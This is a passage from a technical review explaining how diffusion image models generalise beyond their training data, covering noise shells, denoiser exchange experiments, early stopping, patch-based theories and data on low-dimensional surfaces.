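Such a denoiser has the lowest possible squared error, zero, because it recovers every training point exactly from its noisy copies. Its values outside the shells don't affect the training error at this noise level, so infinitely many denoisers achieve zero error. One might return the nearest training point everywhere, another might leave every point outside the shells unchanged, and a third might correctly restore noisy copies of new images.

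Normally distributed noise has some density everywhere, not just within a shell, so strictly speaking the kernel average is the only best denoiser. This makes no practical difference, because no training run would ever draw an example from outside the shells. With $c=50$, they miss fewer than one noisy copy in $10^{21}$ and are still disjoint up to about $r/126$.

At noise levels between $r/115$ and $r/16$, the closest shells intersect, but noisy copies hardly ever land in the intersection. Noisy copies of fresh points mostly miss the training shells here too, and the training data give almost no direct information about the correct output for a new image. The network's output for such an image depends on its architecture, on how training adjusts it, and on what it has learned at other noise levels.

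This limits what denoising can teach about local structure, meaning how the density of the data changes over short distances. In the earlier example of a million normal points in a thousand dimensions, the nearest neighbour is 40.6 away. With $c=5$, coverage begins at a noise level of 3.3, where the noise in each coordinate has 11 times the variance of the data. Noise this large blurs all the detail within the cloud, and at lower levels noisy training points give no information about fresh ones.

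The 1,000 points on a sphere give a much better result, even though the sphere also sits in a thousand dimensions. Coverage begins at a noise level of 0.0043, which is very small compared with the sphere's radius of 1. At $\sigma=0.1$ the typical noisy copy is 3.2 from its source, but the kernel average combines only about ten training points from the same small patch of the sphere, because most of the noise cancels out of the weights.

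### Reading the noise level from position

Most diffusion models give the network the noise level $\sigma$ along with the noisy point. Several papers from 2026 show that the position alone can reveal it. The simplest case is data on a flat $m$-dimensional subspace. The part of the noise perpendicular to the subspace has $d-m$ coordinates, and its squared length is close to $\sigma^2(d-m)$. Sahraee-Ardakan, Delbracio and Milanfar (2026), in *The Geometry of Noise*, therefore estimate

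$$\hat\sigma = \frac{\text{distance from } y \text{ to the subspace}}{\sqrt{d-m}},$$

and show that the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{2(d-m)}$. With $d=3{,}072$ and $m=20$ this is 1.3 per cent. The same coordinates that make every noisy point land far from its source also fix the distance precisely enough to measure the noise.

Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026), in *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality*, extend this to curved surfaces and other sets of low intrinsic dimension. They define the intrinsic dimension $k$ as one plus the logarithm of the number of small balls needed to cover the data. Given a single noisy point, the expected squared relative error in $1/\sigma^2$ is then at most a constant times

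$$\frac1d+\frac{k^2}{d^2}.$$

In simulations with two normal clusters on a plane, the estimates were widely scattered when the plane was the whole space and sharply concentrated when it lay in a high-dimensional space. On photographs of faces and bedrooms, networks that were not given the noise level removed noise as well as identical networks that were given it.

Low intrinsic dimension is sufficient for estimating the noise level $\sigma$ from a noisy point, but not always necessary. If the data are standard normal in all $d$ coordinates, the squared length of a noisy point divided by $d$ is close to $1+\sigma^2$, so its length also gives an estimate of $\sigma$. In 3,072 dimensions, the error in $\sigma^2$ is about 5 per cent at $\sigma=1$. At $\sigma=0.1$, the error is more than twice the true value of $\sigma^2$, because the data's own variation is much larger than the noise.

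Not knowing the noise level hardly affects the identification of the source either. Christensen, Kallsen and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based filtering in high dimensions via score-based diffusions*, study noise of random, unknown strength. If a share $\epsilon$ of the clean data lies within distance $R$ of the noisy point, the posterior probability that the source is farther away than $(1+a)R$ is at most

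$$\frac{(1+a)^{2-d}}{\epsilon}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 training points in 3,072 dimensions and $R$ is the distance to the nearest one, so $\epsilon$ is at least 0.001. Then the chance that the source is more than 1 per cent farther away than the nearest training point is below $6\times10^{-11}$. A 1 per cent margin is fairly strict, since it typically excludes every other training point more than about $7.9\sigma$ from the source.

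A noisy copy of a fresh point, however, gives a misleading reading if we measure its distance from the training points. Zhou and colleagues show that the noise level that best explains a position, given a training point, is about the distance between them divided by $\sqrt d$. For a fresh point at distance $r$ from its nearest training point, this comes to

$$\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{r^2}{\sigma^2d}}.$$

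In 3,072 dimensions, the noise level inferred from distance is 35 per cent too high at $\sigma=r/50$, so the noisy fresh image looks like a training image with more noise. At $\sigma=r/16$ the excess is only 4 per cent, which is the distance from the middle of the shell to its outer edge. A network that receives $\sigma$ can tell, at low noise, that such a point lies outside every training shell. A network that doesn't receive $\sigma$ can't tell this from the distance, because the shells for all noise levels together fill the space.

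## How do diffusion models learn between their training points?

When a diffusion model turns noise into an image, each step uses the denoiser's estimate $\hat x(y)$ of the clean image behind the current point $y$. To lower the noise level from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, the model moves the point part of the way towards the estimate:

$$y' = \hat x(y)+\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,\bigl(y-\hat x(y)\bigr).$$

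Halving the noise level moves the point halfway to the estimate. The denoiser then makes a new estimate from there. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Dodson and colleagues, the noise level falls from 80 to 0.002. The first estimates are blurry averages of many images, and details appear as the noise level falls. Training covers the same range, and each noisy training image gets a randomly chosen noise level.

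### Why the best fit only copies

The kernel average of the training points has the lowest training error, but a model that generates with it can only return training points. Suppose the training points are −1 and 1. At noise level $\sigma$, their kernel average at a point $y$ is $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$. If each step halves the noise level, a point that starts at 0.5 moves as follows.

| Noise level | Position | Estimate |
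|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.0625 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Every positive starting point ends at 1 and every negative one at −1. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute this to positive feedback. As the point gets closer to a training image, that image gets more weight and pulls the point more strongly.

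Yet models trained on large collections mostly generate new images, so a trained network must differ from the function that fits its training data best. Models do sometimes copy, though. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training images from the image generator Stable Diffusion, mostly ones that appeared many times in its training set. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, point out that both novelty and fidelity need explaining. Pure noise would also be new, so a good explanation has to cover why the results still look like real images as well as why networks depart from the best fit.

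### Exchanging denoisers

Dodson and colleagues trained one network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and another on 50,000. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. For data of intrinsic dimension 13, the earlier formula for the ratio of these distances implies that this test would mistake only about one in 1.6 million new images for a copy. But it can miss copies of images that have near-duplicates in the training set.

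By this test, 92.2 per cent of the 256 samples from the network trained on 1,000 images were copies, while the network trained on 50,000 images produced none. Dodson and colleagues then generated images with one network but switched to the other for part of the noise range.

| Noise levels exchanged | Copies from the 1,000-image model | Copies from the 50,000-image model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0% |
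| Above 8.4 | 93.0% | 0% |
| 0.14 to 8.4 | 0% | 92.2% |
| Below 0.14 | 91.0% | 0% |

The middle noise levels determine whether the model copies training images. At high noise, the two networks differ little. Dodson and colleagues prove that the best denoiser there is nearly linear and depends almost entirely on the mean and covariance of the data, which even 1,000 images determine roughly. At low noise, most of the image is already fixed. When $\sigma$ reaches 0.14, the noisy point is only about 8 from its estimate, while a training image is typically 22 from its nearest neighbour. A good denoiser then restores whatever image is there, whether or not it is a copy.

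Another test applied each denoiser once to noisy copies of images outside the training set. Below $\sigma=0.3$, the kernel average of the 1,000 training images almost always returned a copy of one of them. The network trained on the same images did so most often at noise levels between roughly 1 and 5, where the rate peaked at about 26 per cent, and almost never at very low noise. So even a network that copies training images in nine samples out of ten behaves quite differently from the kernel average when given a slightly noisy new image. The noisy examples it was trained on lay in shells around the training images, and slightly noisy new images fall outside those shells.

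### Leaving the middle noise levels out of training

The range from 0.14 to 8.4 is much wider than the window, about 1.4 to 3.0 for these images, in which coverage is high and one training image still holds most of the posterior weight. In a narrower experiment, Dodson and colleagues used 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of cars. With ordinary training, 78.8 per cent of the generated images were copies, but leaving out the noise levels from 1 to 5 reduced this to 0.7 per cent. Image quality also improved slightly, with the Fréchet inception distance (FID) falling from 3.72 to 2.35. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value means a better match. An existing remedy, which adds 2,000 pictures of random noise as a second class, gave 9.0 per cent copies and an FID of 2.58.

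Marion and Wu would not have detected the copying from the FID alone. In their experiments, the score was nearly the same whether they compared the generated images with the training set or with a separate test set, even as the model went from generating new images to copying training images.

Generation still passes through the noise levels from 1 to 5, so the network's estimates there must come from what it learned at higher and lower levels. Those estimates were good enough to produce realistic cars. Copying therefore comes from the training signal at the middle levels, which pushes the network towards individual training images, rather than from the levels themselves.

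The results were similar for 1,024 small grey photographs of faces from the CelebA collection. After ordinary training, 75 per cent of the generated images were copies. Removing steps 100 to 350 of the noise schedule reduced this to 9 per cent, removing steps 100 to 275 to 13 per cent, and removing steps 100 to 200 to 43 per cent. The last gap covers two-fifths of the range from 100 to 350 but gave about half of the reduction, so the lower noise levels in the range, where a single training image has most of the weight, seem to matter more. All nine gaps that Dodson and colleagues tried lay within this range, so the experiment does not show how much an equally wide gap elsewhere would help. Reducing copying also involved a trade-off with image quality, and gaps in the middle of the range gave the best balance.

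### Extrapolating beyond the noise shells

Song and colleagues argue that a network closely matches the kernel average inside the shells where noisy training images lie and departs from it outside them. They call this selective underfitting, and they attribute new images to the regions outside the shells.

They tested the idea on ImageNet with four sizes of transformer. Larger networks were closer to the kernel average on noisy training images, but farther from it at the points they passed through when generating new images. They also measured the distance from both the noisy images and the generation points to the training images, and divided it by the radius $\sigma\sqrt d$ of the shells. The best-matching ratio stayed near 1 for noisy training images, but soon rose well above 1 during generation.

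That rise confirms that, for most of the generation process, the network operates on points unlike its training examples. It cannot explain why the images are new, because any process that ends at a new image must produce the same rise. Near the end, the distance to the nearest training image hardly changes while the radius of the shells shrinks to zero.

In a more informative experiment, Song and colleagues varied the noisy inputs used in training. The correct answers were always the kernel average of a small set of images, but the noisy inputs came from either that set or a larger one. The network generated new images when the inputs came from the small set, but copied the small set when they came from many more images. This happened with both transformers and convolutional networks.

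The result rules out the simple explanation that these networks cannot represent a function that copies. They readily learn one if they are trained on the copying answer at enough points. The result also complements the experiment with cars. Song and colleagues produced copying by adding training signals towards a few images, while Dodson and colleagues prevented it by removing such signals.

Selective underfitting explains why generated images are new better than it explains why they look realistic. Most functions that match the kernel average inside the shells would turn a noisy new image into nonsense. The choice of network and training method affects which of these functions the network learns. For example, Song and colleagues found that REPA, a technique that aligns a network's internal features with those of an existing image model, greatly improved image quality but barely changed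 the network's outputs inside the shells. For the same training error, networks with more convolution also generated better images than transformers, although transformers reached a low training error with less computation. Song and colleagues leave open the question of how networks come to extrapolate well.

### Stopping before copying begins

Diffusion models also take time to learn to copy their training images. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks with four million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale face photographs. The networks started to generate good faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs they had. They started copying after about 300 steps per photograph, which is 3 million steps for ten thousand photographs. On these figures, a model trained on more than about 330 photographs goes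 through a period in which its images are good and new, and each additional photograph lengthens this period by about 300 steps.

A simplified model shows how such a delay can arise. Bonnaire and colleagues analyse a network with two layers in which training changes only the second. Its training then splits into independent components, and after time $\tau$ the network has learned a share

$$1-e^{-\lambda\tau}$$

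of a component with learning rate $\lambda$. In their model, these rates form two groups. The fast group corresponds to the broad shape of the data and does not depend on the number of examples. The slow group corresponds to details of the particular training set, and becomes slower as the set grows. If the rates are 1 and 0.001, say, then at $\tau=5$ the network has learned 99 per cent of a fast component and 0.5 per cent of a slow one.

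The number of times the network has seen each image does not alone determine when copying begins. With batches of 512 images, copying began after 300 steps per photograph in the set, when each photograph had appeared about 150,000 times, whatever the size of the set. But Bonnaire and colleagues also trained on the whole set at every step, so that each photograph appeared equally often in small and large sets, and copying still began later in the larger ones.

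Marion and Wu confirmed the linear delay on CIFAR-10, with 2,048 to 16,384 images. But they found that doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before copying began. If this pattern continued until each batch contained the whole training set, the number of steps before copying would not depend on the size of the set, contrary to what Bonnaire and colleagues found. Marion and Wu tried batches of only 16 to 128 images and used a different training algorithm, so the two results may apply to different conditions.

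Marion and Wu consider the absence of copying in large models largely explained, because with enough data, copying would begin only after more training than is realistic. They think the open question is what a network learns before then. Their results suggest that this depends on more than the ratio of parameters to data. More data and more parameters each improved the best images a network generated before copying began, but more data delayed copying, while more parameters made it start sooner.

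### Working on small patches

Kamb and Ganguli propose an answer to that question for convolutional networks, which compute each output pixel from a limited surrounding area. Within that area, they assume, the network does as well as it can. The best denoiser under this restriction is again a kernel average, but each pixel $q$ has its own weights, which depend only on the patch $P$ around it:

$$\hat x_q(y)=\sum_i w_i^{(q)}\,x_{i,q},\qquad w_i^{(q)}\propto e^{-\|y_P-x_{i,P}\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

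Different parts of an image can then follow different training images. In a further version, a patch can match training patches from any position, because a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position.

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A kernel average of whole images can generate only these two. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, each pixel in the finished image only has to match the majority colour of the patch around it. Any pattern of vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfies this rule. If opposite edges of the image join up, an image 32 pixels wide has 4,870,846 such patterns, including the two training images.

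The method still learns from nearby examples, but the examples are patches rather than whole images. A colour patch of 3 by 3 pixels has 27 coordinates, compared with 3,072 for a whole CIFAR-10 image, and 1,000 of these images contain 900,000 such patches. A new patch is therefore likely to have a close neighbour even if the whole image has none. The method copies patches and assembles them into new images.

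Kamb and Ganguli ran their method and the trained networks from the same starting noise and compared the results image by image. They scored the match with $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than a constant. The median was about 0.9 or higher on four image collections. To get this match, they had to measure the patch size in the trained networks. The patch size shrinks from most of the image at high noise to less than about 5 pixels late in generation. Patches this small can't keep distant parts of an image consistent, which explains why both the method and the networks produced trousers with three legs.

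Many diffusion models also contain attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image. For one such network, the median $r^2$ fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a kernel average of whole images. Where the method produced a jumble of patches, the network often produced a recognisable object, which the patch theory does not explain.

Patch averaging also fits the training data well, so low training error does not rule it out. In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024) compared patch averages with whole-image averages on noisy training images and found them practically identical at low noise. The earlier formula for rival training points suggests why. If two images are 22 apart and differ evenly across all coordinates, their 27-coordinate patches are about 2.1 apart. At $\sigma=0.1$, the chance that noise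 makes the wrong patch look closer is $\Phi(-10.3)$, so a single patch identifies its source. At $\sigma=1$ the chance is 15 per cent, and the network needs a larger patch. Real patches vary, however, and two patches of plain sky may be almost identical. On a noisy new image, the two methods behave very differently, because its patches can match several training images at once.

### Where does the patch size come from?

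Convolution cannot be the whole explanation. Niedoba and colleagues found that four networks departed from the kernel average in similar ways, and some of them were transformers, which can connect any two parts of an image. In the network they examined most closely, half of an output pixel's sensitivity to its input came from a 3 by 3 patch at $\sigma=0.03$ and from a 13 by 13 patch at $\sigma=30$.

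Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, trace these patterns to correlations between pixels. Their starting point is the best linear denoiser, known as the Wiener filter. For each principal direction of the data, with variance $v$, it keeps a share

$$\frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}$$

of the noisy image's deviation from the mean. At $\sigma=1$ it keeps 99 per cent in a direction with variance 100 and 1 per cent in one with variance 0.01. In natural images, the directions with high variance are mostly broad, smooth patterns, so the filter preserves the coarse structure of a new image and removes fine noise. As the noise falls, each output pixel depends on a smaller area around it. Trained convolutional networks and transformers showed similar patterns of dependence.

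In one experiment, researchers added a faint letter W, in a random colour, to every training image, so that all the pixels in the W varied together. At low noise, an output pixel normally depends only on its surroundings, but the trained convolutional network now used pixels from the whole W, so the change in the data had overridden any bias towards compact patches.

They then replaced the square patches with areas calculated from the correlations. The table gives the average $r^2$ between each method's images and those of a trained network.

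| Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ faces | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel average of whole images | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Patches, Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Patches, Niedoba and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Areas from correlations, Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A second network of the same design | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

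Kamb and Ganguli's method scores far lower here than the median of about 0.9 in their own CIFAR-10 tests, although both groups used convolutional networks without attention. How well the method matches a network evidently depends on the network, the calibration and the scoring. None of the methods matches the network nearly as well as a second trained network does, so something systematic is still missing from all of them.

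The success of the Wiener filter is relevant to how much nearby examples matter, because the filter needs no training image that resembles the new one. It pools all the training images into one mean and one covariance matrix. It is local only within the image, where each pixel depends mainly on those around it. On two of the three collections, it predicted the network better than either patch method did.

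Lukoianov and colleagues conclude that the architecture's main role is to capture patterns of dependence already present in the data. But the architecture can limit which patterns a network captures. One of Kamb and Ganguli's networks could use at most 17 by 17 pixels of each 32 by 32 face at a time, and the faces it generated had less structure than those from a network that could use the whole image.

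### Data on a low-dimensional surface

When data have low intrinsic dimension, a denoiser can remove most of the noise without relying on nearby training points. In the earlier example, 1,000 points lie on a sphere of radius 1 in a thousand-dimensional space. If the sphere is centred at the origin, three of the points are usually enough to determine the three-dimensional subspace that contains it. At low noise, a good denoiser can project a noisy point onto this subspace and rescale the result to length 1.

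This reduces the error from about $31.6\sigma$ to $1.4\sigma$. At $\sigma=0.01$ the remaining error is 0.014, while the nearest training point to a new point is typically 0.053 away, so the denoiser restores new points more accurately than copying could. On training points, copying would reduce the error to zero, but the general rule has already removed 99.8 per cent of the squared error, so copying would gain little. This may be one reason networks learn to copy so late.

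Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis*, extend this picture to curved surfaces. They show that at low noise, the best denoiser for unlimited data is nearly a projection, which maps each input to the closest point on the surface. The density of the data across the surface affects only a smaller correction. They therefore propose a training procedure that learns the projection first and then the correction, and prove error rates whose exponents depend on the intrinsic dimension.

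Their guarantees require a smooth surface without edges, and their analysis of the projection stage assumes unlimited data and an infinitely wide network. The procedure also differs from ordinary diffusion training, though a practical version matched or beat comparable models on images of digits and on molecules. Marion and Wu object more broadly that many proofs of this kind concern the function with the lowest training error and depend on limits to the network's capacity, while the networks in common use are large enough to memorise their training sets. Low intrinsic dimension makes a good denoiser easier to learn, but it does not by itself explain why training finds that denoiser before one that copies the training examples.

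### Which experiments separate the explanations?

Training a network for longer can show whether it is unable to copy or has not yet learned to. If networks could only ever work on small patches, more training would never produce copies of whole images. Marion and Wu's networks copied when they trained long enough on 2,048 images, and so did those of Bonnaire and colleagues on small sets. For networks that can see the whole image, patch averaging therefore describes what they learn early or from large data sets. On this reading, it is compatible with early stopping, which explains when copying begins, while patch averaging helps to explain what the images look like before then.

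Selective underfitting and the patch experiments are harder to reconcile. Song and colleagues say that networks do not underfit inside the noise shells. Niedoba and colleagues measured four CIFAR-10 networks on noisy training images, which lie inside the shells, and found large departures from the kernel average at noise levels from about 0.3 to 10. This is largely the same range in which exchanging denoisers decides whether a model copies. Song and colleagues found, on a compressed form of ImageNet, that the departures inside the shells shrink as networks grow, so networks may underfit inside the shells too, but less than they do outside.

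Song and colleagues also report that a large network recovers the original from a noisy training image over most of the noise range. This is weak evidence of memorisation at low noise, where any good denoiser would also recover a new image, but much stronger evidence at high noise, where the details of a new image would be lost.

In a 2024 paper, Zahra Kadkhodaie, Florentin Guth and colleagues tested how much the individual training images matter. They trained pairs of networks on face collections with no image in common, then generated images from both networks starting from the same noise. When the collections were small, each network reproduced its own training images, but with 100,000 images each, the two networks generated nearly identical new faces. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) repeated the experiment with a more standard network that receives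 the noise level as an input, and also found a transition from memorisation to generalisation.

When two networks have no training images in common, copying the same neighbours cannot explain their agreement. The agreement must come from statistics shared by both collections, from the design of the networks, or from both. It does not prove that the faces follow the true distribution, since two networks of the same design could make the same errors.
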